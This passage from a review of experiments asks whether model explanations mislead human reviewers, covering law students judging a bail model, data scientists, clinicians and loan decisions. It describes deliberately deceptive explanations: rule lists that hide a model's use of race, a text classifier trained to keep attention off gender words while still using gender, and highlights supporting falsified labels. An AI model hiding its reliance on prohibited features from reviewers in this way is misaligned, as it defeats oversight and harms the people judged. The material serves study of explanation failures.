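The students who trusted the model after reading E3 were not necessarily careless. A sound model that actually followed E3's rules could have come with the same explanation, and approving that model might have been reasonable. The experiment included no such model, so it did not test how well students tell good models from bad ones in general. It shows that they approved a bad model when the explanation hid the reason to reject it.

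A careful reader might still have refused to answer yes, since nothing in E3 guaranteed that the model ignored race. The warning about correlation was meant to convey this, but it is easy to misread. A law student could take it to mean that missed court dates do not cause crime, when the point was that the model might not use missed court dates at all. About 15 of the 19 students who saw E1 or E3 approved the model despite the warning. Every student saw the warning, so the study can't show whether it had any effect.

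The other clue was the fidelity figure of 98.2%. The test set held about 8,000 defendants, so E3 and the model gave different predictions for about 144 of them. The paper does not identify them. The made-up defendant above would be one of them if he were African American, and a reviewer would want to know how many of the 144 are like him.

The model labels an African American defendant risky for having no college education and no partner at home, which could describe a great many people. E3 would clear many of them if they had clean records. If the reported fidelity is right, at most 1.8% of the test set can be defendants whom the model labels risky and E3 clears. This seems low for such broad rules. A breakdown of fidelity by race would help settle the matter, but the paper does not give one.

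Balagopalan and colleagues found small racial gaps in fidelity on recidivism records, but they did not build their surrogates to hide anything, so little can be inferred from their results about the bail study. Even if the students had seen fidelity broken down by race, it might not have alarmed them. If half of the defendants in the bail test set were Black and all 144 disagreements concerned them, fidelity for Black defendants would still be 96.4%.

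### Law students in place of judges

The students had already voted on which features a model should leave out, and Lakkaraju and Bastani built both the model and the explanations around those votes. Voting may have made the students quicker to reject anything that mentioned race. It also meant that E3 contained the features they had asked for. A company could easily guess that reviewers would object to race, but it would rarely have such a precise record of their preferences.

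E3 is misleading only if the model deserved rejection, and that verdict rests on the answers of about 11 students from the same pool. The model ignores the criminal records of African American defendants, so even readers who accept the use of race where it improves predictions might object to it. But the study asked only for a yes or no and did not measure how strongly anyone objected or what they objected to.

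The students' answers had no real consequences. A court buying a model would ask how accurate it is and how it compares with the judges' own decisions, and would probably discuss it in a committee. The paper does not mention showing the students an accuracy figure. The students also did not judge any defendants, so the study measured whether they said they trusted the model, not whether they relied on it.

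Law students can be poor substitutes for judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case materials to 31 US federal judges and 91 students at elite American law schools, varying which law applied and how sympathetic the case was. The students followed the law rather than sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed such experiments in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and concluded that we are likely to learn how judges decide only from fairly realistic studies, particularly those with real judges.

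Both works concern rulings on cases. Approving software is a different task, and it may fall to an administrator with no legal training. The works don't show whether judges would be easier or harder to mislead about a bail model than students, but they do make it unsafe to treat the 88% as an estimate for courts. The comparison between groups of students is more reliable, because what each student saw was assigned at random.

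### Six students who could question the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani proposed two remedies. The first, which they did not test, was to use explanations that describe what causes a model's predictions. The second was to let readers question the model, which they tried with the six students who had not taken part in the main survey. These students could use MUSE to request different views of the same model, such as a list of rules sorted by race to show how it treats defendants of different races. One of the six trusted the model.

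One in six is 16.7%, close to the 9.1% for students who saw the model's own rules, but the 95% interval is about 3% to 56%. The difference from E3 would be hard to explain by chance alone (p ≈ 0.01 on the inferred counts). However, the paper does not state that students were randomly assigned to the interactive version, and it does not report what they asked.

Interaction itself may have little to do with the result. MUSE answered questions about race accurately, so these students could see what readers of E2 saw, and they reacted the same way. They also knew to ask about race because they had marked the prohibited features beforehand. If the company selling the model also controlled the tool, it could block rules that mention race, as the search for E3 did. Asking about race would then no longer protect readers, and they might feel more confident because they had asked.

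Earlier tests of MUSE do not show whether questioning a model protects people from being misled. Lakkaraju and colleagues asked 11 people five questions about how a depression model would label certain patients, and gave them explanations organised around the features in each question. They answered 98.3% correctly, in 78 seconds on average. People with a standard MUSE explanation answered 94.5% correctly and took 160 seconds. The study measured how well people could read the rules they were shown, and reading them well does not help when they leave out the feature that matters.

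A larger study of interaction had less encouraging results. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let people change the facts in a record and see how the model's prediction changed, which in principle is the right way to find out whether a model uses race. Their tasks included predicting which defendants would reoffend. Participants found the interactive version more useful, but their decisions did not improve. When asked which features were important, they were more likely than people with fixed explanations to name age and race, and less likely to pick out the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

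Liu and colleagues suspected that interaction had reinforced biases people already held. Both results can be right, because their participants were trying to predict crimes, whereas the six law students were deciding whether a model was acceptable. A reader who is quick to suspect that a model uses race will catch one that does, but may also wrongly suspect one that doesn't.

Chatbots may carry a different risk. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* that people relied too heavily on a model when they could discuss its explanations with an assistant powered by a language model. They suggested that such tools make people think they understand more than they do.

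### Related experiments up to 2026

No direct replication of the bail study appears to have been published by December 2026, but several later experiments address parts of the same question.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) gives some support for the law students' reaction to seeing race and gender. The study tested five tools for visualising explanations, including LIME, on people without expertise in machine learning. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias. The study also found that changing a visualisation's design could make a model seem less biased, which raised trust even when people still understood the explanation well.

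The closest successor to the bail study is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026). Its model predicted who would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must take to practise, using the single rule that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

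Correll and colleagues recruited 83 people online and divided them into three groups. Everyone saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's prediction for each and a note on who had developed the model. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third group saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with others, and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. All the information was correct, but none of it explained how the model worked. Participants then judged whether each candidate would pass.

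| | Least information | Accuracy added | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Score on a trust scale | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rating of racial fairness (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw all the information agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. No participant worked out the rule. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

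These participants could see each candidate's race and gender, yet most did not object. The law students objected when they read a rule that began with race, whereas here race was one fact in a profile that also listed grades and class rank. Showing readers a prohibited feature may not be enough to make them object unless they can also see how the model uses it.

The higher agreement is harder to interpret than the higher trust. The fullest display also gave people more information about the candidates, and someone who learned that similar candidates had passed might have predicted a pass without trusting the model.

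In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by contrast, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that people given plausible explanations that did not reflect how an AI worked were less likely to follow it than people given none. The participants used the AI to help them tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones, but mostly went with their own intuition. People may be harder to sway about a song they can judge for themselves than about a model they know only through its explanation.

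The newest experiment in criminal justice tested the effect of showing people an AI's bias instead of hiding it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated. For each person, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap was smallest when people saw the bias charts, and the researchers concluded that the charts had made decisions fairer.

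The number of decisions could explain this more simply. People made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and a gap calculated from only a few decisions will usually be large even for someone with no bias. The last column below shows what the average gap would be if people decided every case by coin toss.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap found | Average gap from coin tosses |
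|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter. But the gaps they found are close to what coin tosses would produce, so there is little evidence that disclosing the bias changed anyone's decisions.

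## Who is misled: students, data scientists and doctors (2019 to 2023)

The law students in the bail study read lists of rules. Many explanations take other forms, such as shaded words in a text or coloured patches on an X-ray, and many people who read them at work are experts in the subject or in machine learning. Experts cannot see a feature that an explanation leaves out, and the experiments of these years found that they often accepted flaws even when the explanation displayed them. They did so even though a doctor should notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray, and a data scientist should know what a chart of feature scores can and cannot show.

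### Highlights that leave out gender

Many text models give each word an attention weight, which sets how much the word contributes when the model combines the text into one prediction. The weights add up to 100%, and software can display them by shading the words, which makes them look like a feature attribution. Researchers had already used this shading to check for gender bias in models that predict people's occupations. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model could pass this check and still use gender.

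Their classifier predicted from short biographies whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers made gender even more predictive by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male non-surgeons. Words that reveal gender, such as "she" and "Mr", made up 6.5% of the text but received about half of the classifier's attention. The classifier was right 96.4% of the time. Without the gender words, accuracy fell to 93.8% according to the paper's text, but its results table gives 93.8% for a simpler model and 93.3% for the one the readers judged.

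Pruthi and colleagues then trained a version of the classifier to keep its attention off the gender words. Those words received less than 0.1% of the attention, and accuracy did not fall. This is possible because the network passes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so its internal record of the word "medicine" can also carry the fact that the biography began with "Ms". In a related task, identifying a person's gender, the researchers set the remaining attention on gender words to zero, and a network of this type still got more than 99% of cases right.

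Unlike the bail study, this experiment used no surrogate. The shading correctly displayed numbers from inside the model, but it was not a faithful explanation because it did not show that the prediction depended on gender.

Three graduate students who knew nothing about the research judged the highlights. Each looked at 50 predictions from the original model, 50 from the altered one and 50 from a third model with a cruder alteration devised by another research group. For each prediction, they said whether gender had influenced it. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

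| Highlights | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Rating of the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 3.00 |
| Attention kept off gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Cruder alteration | 0% | 1.00 |

The cruder method pushed attention as far as possible from where the original model had put it. For most biographies, nearly all the attention landed on a single uninformative word, and all three readers gave these highlights the lowest rating. Pruthi's method took attention away only from the gender words, so words like "medicine" stayed highlighted and the explanation matched what the readers already knew should matter.

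The bail study could not show whether mentioning desired features increases trust. The gap between the ratings of 1.00 and 2.67 suggests that plausible content matters a good deal, although the students were rating the highlights, not the model. Even the crude highlights, which the students could tell were nonsense, did not make anyone suspect that the model relied on gender.

With three readers, average ratings of 3.00 and 2.67 mean totals of nine and eight points, so the honest and misleading highlights differ by a single point. The students agreed almost perfectly about gender, probably because they could answer by checking whether a gender word was shaded. The "no" option also read "I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction", a fair answer for someone who had seen only the altered highlights. The experiment shows that such highlights remove the evidence of bias,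 but not how firmly the readers believed that the model ignored gender.

### Highlights that support a false label

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) describes a larger experiment that tested a different deception. Participants saw film reviews that a model had labelled positive or negative. Sometimes the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that best supported the false one. A favourable review might then appear as negative, with its few complaints highlighted. Participants were shown the whole review, so they could check the label by reading it.

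The researchers recruited 200 online workers in the United States and gave each of them 25 reviews. They dropped 60 people who spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer every time, which left 3,500 answers. The remaining participants rated how much they agreed that each label was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for the model's real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but very small, given that the model's real labels were right 87% of the time in testing.

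No group saw the labels alone, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the highlights. People may have agreed with whatever label they saw. Five seconds is also a lenient minimum for reading a film review, so some of those kept in the analysis may have skimmed. The paper lists participants' ages and education but doesn't compare answers between groups, so it can't show who resisted.

Detectors that the researchers trained on labelled examples did much better than people, with over 90% accuracy once the deception was strong enough. But Schneider and colleagues proved that some deceptions are undetectable without knowledge of the subject. If a model consistently calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and its explanations match, someone who doesn't know what a cat is can't notice. Testing whether knowledge of the subject is enough to catch a flawed model, or whether a reader needs knowledge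 of machine learning instead, requires experiments on people with such knowledge.

### Readers who build models

Most explanation tools were made for data scientists. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists about problems they met at work. The researchers then built six such problems into an exercise with census data on income, and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work through it.

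Some participants had SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The others had a tool that displayed a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate score for each feature. That tool's charts show how the model itself works, so an inaccurate surrogate can't have caused any misreading of them.

For one of the problems, the researchers changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Careless handling of missing values can introduce the same kind of error into real data sets. The models learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to have a high income, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

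| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Ages overwritten with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The questions led people towards the last two problems. One question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well now. The other four problems were flaws in the data. Participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing.

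The tools worked as their makers intended, at least for the spike at 38. One participant said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", then decided that it made sense. Another reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience with machine learning. About half saw normal charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. If the content of an explanation matters to experts, the second group should have been much more reluctant to use the model.

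Participants with scrambled charts were less confident than the first group that the model was reasonable, but just as confident that the explanations were. They were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated it favourably for deployment. One person with scrambled charts explained that a college education, a full-time private job, marriage and white race pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

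Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores on the charts measured. About half completely misunderstood the scores, often taking them for the model's predictions. One participant concluded from a normal ranking of features that ethnicity and gender had little influence on the model. A ranking can't show that, because permitted features such as marital status may act as proxies.

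More experienced people gave lower deployment ratings, which suggests that knowledge of machine learning helps a little. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the relationships are weak. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model, so it accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation. Some participants did not fit the pattern. One with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no red flags in the scrambled charts.

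The survey included only people who had worked with machine learning, so it can't show how they compare with people who haven't. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people familiar with AI trusted misleading explanations less than novices did, though the effect was uneven across levels of familiarity.

The survey also had no group that worked without the tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, which asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model and its data. Of these, 25 had only the usual programming environment, and the rest also had one of four explanation tools.

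| | No explanation tool | Four explanation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 41% to 44% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |

People with the tools seem to have looked at a chart and stopped once they found an answer that looked good enough. People who used the two interactive tools did no better than those with fixed charts. Prior experience did not make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer. Those who had spent more hours with explanation tools were somewhat less likely to pick the wrong answer that a chart suggested at first glance, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation in such mistakes. People who answered more accurately also tended to be less confident, so a practitioner's confidence is a poor sign that a model has passed a careful review.

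The experiment may exaggerate the harm. For every question, the researchers had written a wrong answer that would look right to someone reading the charts. People in the group without a tool saw those charts only if they asked for a hint, so they had less reason to choose the wrong answer. The evidence that the tools encouraged haste is stronger than the evidence that they generally reduce accuracy by 15 to 18 percentage points.

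### Readers who know the subject

Most people who must decide whether to accept a model's advice are experts in something other than machine learning. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested the effect of such expertise by studying the same people as experts at one task and novices at another. The study had three tasks, and its participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors.

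In the first task, people had to tell male monarch butterflies from females, and the researchers taught only the students how to do it. In the second, they had to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar-looking species, and the researchers taught everyone. In the third, they had to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught nobody how to do this, so the doctors had only their medical training and the students had none.

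In each task, participants saw four pictures, each supposedly classified by a different model with 97% accuracy, and imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt the models. Each picture had highlights on either a relevant or an irrelevant part, and an "F-score" that was either extremely high, such as 0.95, or extremely low, such as 0.05. Participants had learned that this score measured the explanation's faithfulness. They recommended or rejected each model on a five-step scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from −2 to 2.

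The table shows how many points each cue added to the average rating. In each pair, the first number applies when the other cue was favourable and the second when it was not.

| | Relevant highlights | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sexes: doctors (novices) | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |
| Butterfly sexes: students (taught) | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| X-rays: students (novices) | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.09 |
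| X-rays: doctors (trained) | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |

People who knew the subject mostly followed the highlights and judged the model by whether the explanation agreed with their prior knowledge. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats". When everyone had learned to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, both students and doctors followed the highlights and largely ignored the score. This habit apparently requires very little expertise, since learning about one wing marking was enough.

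Following the highlights was partly sensible, because a doctor should reject a model if a trustworthy explanation shows that it relies on the wrong part of a lung. The doctors' mistake was to keep following the highlights when they were shown a very low score, which meant, in effect, that the explanation did not describe the model. They still rated models 1.11 points higher when the highlights were relevant.

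The evidence about novices is weaker. Han and colleagues concluded that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the score had only a small effect on the students judging X-rays, and that effect could easily be due to chance. The conclusion rests mainly on doctors judging butterflies, and even for them only one of the two effects was statistically significant.

The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean what this report calls fidelity. The F-score measures how often the explanation gives the same or nearly the same output as the model on slightly altered copies of a case. A misleading surrogate can do well on such a measure, as the rules that hid race from the law students did. A novice who relied on those rules' score would have approved the bail model too. The novices in this study therefore relied on something different from the experts, but no safer, because a misleading explanation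 can also score well.

The study's results warrant caution because the models did not exist, and the researchers drew the highlights by hand to make them clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. Real explanations are rarely so clear-cut, and few real reviewers see a score of 0.05 next to one of 0.95.

The paper also contains some apparent errors. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36. That gives 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001. The results it marks as significant meet the correct threshold, although several would miss the printed one. The paper gives the same two test statistics (5.78 and 4.50) for the doctors' response to highlights on the X-rays and for one group in the second butterfly task, even though the averages differ. One pair is probably a copying mistake.

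The description of who was excluded is also puzzling. Experts were included only if they had classified all four pictures correctly on their own. Novices were supposedly included only if they had got all four wrong, which someone guessing would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing. Yet the published averages fit the inclusion of all 22 students as X-ray novices and 20 of the 22 doctors as butterfly novices. The researchers more likely excluded novices who had got all four right. None of this undermines the finding about experts, who responded strongly to the highlights in all three tasks.

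### Clinicians with a biased model

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured whether explanations stopped clinicians from acting on a bad model's output. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

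Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Randomly chosen clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps laid over the X-rays to show the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

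The maps showed the bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted signs outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Like the snow behind the wolves, these were plainly irrelevant features.

| Help from a model | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no help, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
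| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy substantially, and the heat maps restored little of it. Clinicians who saw the maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, since 7.2 points would be almost two thirds of the loss, but it does rule out full protection. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the loss was mainly in specificity, which means that the biased model led clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients did not have.

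These results seem to conflict with Han's, where doctors firmly rejected models that focused on the wrong place. Different tasks may explain this. Han asked doctors to judge the model and showed them the picture only to inform that judgement. Jabbour's clinicians had to diagnose a patient, so judging the model would have been an extra step. They also had to recognise that a patch over the ribs or spine signified a flaw. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that two thirds of them did not know AI models could be systematically biased.

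The clinicians answered an online survey and their median age was 34, so more senior doctors at the bedside might behave differently. But the trial is much larger than the other experiments on experts, and it measured reliance instead of stated trust. The clinicians also had a better chance of noticing the flaw than the law students did because it was visible, and clinicians who miss a visible flaw are unlikely to find one that an explanation hides.

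### Professionals in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of professionals have had mixed results. A systematic review of explanations in medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that they raised trust in 24 of 33 assessments. Higher trust is good only if it is warranted. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

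Experts may also doubt advice and still take it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones. The study concerned recommendations more than explanations, but it suggests that low trust scores are not proof that people will reject bad advice.

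Direct comparisons of novices and professionals are rare. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared student and qualified radiographers who received feedback from an AI. The qualified radiographers were more accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The qualified group included people who had only recently finished training, and everyone viewed the images on personal devices, which may have reduced any advantage of experience.

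Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, the review also lists that study among three where reliance on the AI was sometimes excessive or biased.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) offers similar evidence. Participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, using an AI's predictions either alone or with explanations. When the AI was wrong, confidence fell by an average of 0.154 among people who saw explanations and 0.056 among those who did not. When the AI was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without them. Useful explanations should have these effects, but the standard errors were large, and the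 researchers called for a bigger study to confirm the results.

One comment in the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues illustrates another problem with relying on expertise. A law student correctly judged the model unfair, reasoning that test scores, grades and class rank are imperfect predictors of who will pass. The objection was well informed, but the model used only race and gender. The student's knowledge of law school had made a false account of the model believable.

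## From stated trust to decisions: proxies and altered scores (2022 to 2024)

The law students in the bail study said whether they would trust a model, but never had to act on its advice. The trial of clinicians with a biased model measured decisions, but only their accuracy. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups measured whether explanations made people's decisions more or less equal between men and women or between racial groups. In one of these experiments, explanations helped people see that a model was unfair but still led them to follow it.

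### A loan model and women's colleges

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people to judge applicants for small loans with a model's help. Each profile listed the loan's size and purpose and the applicant's state, occupation and employment status, all taken from real loans on the website Prosper. Participants saw the model's prediction and then said whether they expected the applicant to repay on time. The researchers counted a "yes" as accepting the applicant.

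American law forbids lenders to consider gender, so the Prosper records did not include it. Goyal and colleagues assigned each borrower a made-up gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, then trained their models on this data. One model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's college, a proxy for gender because some of the colleges admitted mainly women. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so prestige should have mattered little. The other features on the screen were at most weakly correlated with gender.

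The researchers measured equality by demographic parity. Aïvodji and colleagues had subtracted one group's acceptance rate from the other's, but Goyal and colleagues divided them:

parity = P(ŷ = 1 | woman) / P(ŷ = 1 | man),

where ŷ = 1 means that the applicant is accepted. A parity of 1 means equal rates. In each round of ten applicants, the model accepted two of the five women and three of the five men, so its parity was 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. American guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact on the disadvantaged group. Goyal and colleagues applied this four-fifths rule to lending, and the model fails it. To pass while accepting 60% of the men, it would have to accept at least 48% of the women.

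Demographic parity does not measure whether the people accepted would repay. Daish and colleagues point out that when two groups differ in how many of their members qualify, a decision-maker can reach parity by accepting unqualified people from one of them. The ratio is also coarse for a single participant, because accepting one more woman in a round would raise it from 0.67 to 1. Only averages over many participants are very informative.

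Of the 350 participants, 206 also saw an explanation in the form of a bar chart, which showed how far each displayed feature had pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late". The models were simple weighted sums, and the bars came from their actual weights. The charts left out nine features that the models used but the profiles did not show. They accurately showed the effects of gender and college.

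### Noticing bias and following it anyway

After the first ten applicants, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the AI was fair across genders. The table shows how adding explanations affected these ratings and participants' decisions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Model | Fairness rating | Parity of decisions | Share of women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
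| Uses gender | −0.89* | −0.13* | −13 points* |
| Uses college | +0.11 | −0.10* | −7 points* |

People whose explanation showed a bar for gender rated the model almost one point less fair, while a bar for college had no such effect. Yet with both models, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women, and their acceptance of men did not change significantly. They accepted about two fewer women for every three participants with the gender model, and about one fewer with the college model.

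Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people judged colleges by their own impressions, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". With explanations, some judged colleges as the model did, writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college" while praising the co-educational ones. The chart had given them a seemingly legitimate reason to turn women down. People who saw the gender model's charts often wrote that they were trying to ignore gender. That may be hard to do, because someone who disregards the gender bar but starts from the model's prediction is still using a number that includes gender.

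The researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the model, which may exaggerate the effect. Participants who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to accept her or stay neutral. If the model had predicted "late" for her, a neutral answer counted as a rejection. Part of the fall in parity could therefore come from people who doubted the model but did not overrule it, though doubt that leaves the decision unchanged does little to help the applicant.

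Explanations also raised accuracy, by about 4 points with the gender model and 2 with the college model. This was almost inevitable because women in the invented data repaid less often, so anyone who turned down more women was right more often. A lender who monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the explanations were working.

Wang, Liang and Yin reported a similar result in 2023 in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*. Their participants played travel agents who bid for rooms in New York with the help of a model that predicted each host's asking price. The more biased of two models predicted lower prices for Black hosts, and its explanations showed that race had lowered them. Explanations made bids less equal between Black and white hosts. Participants then bid in a second round without the model, and Wang and colleagues no longer found significant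 inequality, although Goyal and colleagues describe the unfairness in this study as lasting after the model was gone.

Money may explain part of the result. Agents earned more from a low bid, provided it met the asking price, and in the real data Black hosts charged an average of $135 a night, compared with $162 for white hosts with similar listings. Agents could therefore profit from an explanation that pointed to race, and they may have understood the bias and used it.

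Extra information had a similar effect in the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, which borrowed its fairness questions from the loan study. People who saw the fullest display followed the model in 89.3% of its errors, compared with 75.3% in the other groups.

The college model shows that an honest explanation can fail a reviewer in the same way as a misleading one. E3, the rule list that led law students to trust the bail model, hid that model's use of race by citing criminal record instead. The loan chart was not misleading in this sense, because it showed the college model's actual weights, but readers who did not connect college with gender still missed the unfairness. A faithful explanation lists the features a model uses, but readers also have to know what those features stand for and act on that knowledge.

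### Telling people about the bias

Goyal and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. After the first round, every participant read a notice that described the four-fifths rule and said the model had failed it. Some participants with the college model also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The rest got only a general warning about proxies, with postcode and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the changes from the first round to the second.

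| Model and disclosure | Rating, no explanations | Parity, no explanations | Rating, with explanations | Parity, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: bias notice | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| College: bias notice | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| College: bias notice and college chart | −0.42* | +0.06 | −0.66* | +0.16* |

Among people without explanations, only the college chart significantly changed opinions, and no disclosure significantly changed decisions. Both disclosures about the college model changed opinions and decisions among people with explanations. With the gender model, the notice led people with explanations to accept 8 points more women, a significant increase, but the gain in parity was not significant. Their opinions about that model hardly changed, probably because the explanations had already lowered them.

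The data are not quite enough to show that disclosure works only in combination with explanations. The groups without explanations were smaller (45 to 51 people, compared with 68 or 69), so the same change was harder to detect in them. For the gender model, parity rose by the same amount with and without explanations. Even for the full disclosure about colleges, the difference between gains of 0.06 and 0.16 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the published figures, and could be due to chance.

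Explanations had lowered parity by 0.10 to 0.13, and disclosure only brought it back to about where it would have been with neither. Goyal and colleagues found that people who received both rated the models between 0.27 and 1.01 points less fair than people who received neither, but the parity of their decisions differed by no more than 0.03 in either direction, and none of those differences in parity was significant. A lender therefore has a reason to provide both if the aim is to help staff recognise bias, but no evidence that the pair makes decisions more equal than the bare prediction does. Disclosure is still worth adding if explanations are going to appear anyway. Under every condition, people's decisions were more equal than the model's.

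The before-and-after comparison also has flaws. Everyone read at least the bias notice, so there was no control group for measuring how much decisions would have changed with practice alone. Between the rounds, participants answered a survey question about whether the AI was fair across genders, which was a hint, especially for people whose profiles had never mentioned gender. They also read in the notice that decision-makers "should follow the 80% rule", and some may have accepted more women because they took this as an instruction.

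Other participants understood the problem but had trouble acting on it. One, who had read the notice but not seen the college chart, suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to recognise a discriminatory prediction. Several who had seen the chart could not remember which colleges were which. A few were unmoved, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who already tended to trust AI were less likely to notice the bias through colleges. They also made less equal decisions when they first saw the explanations, though disclosure weakened this tendency.

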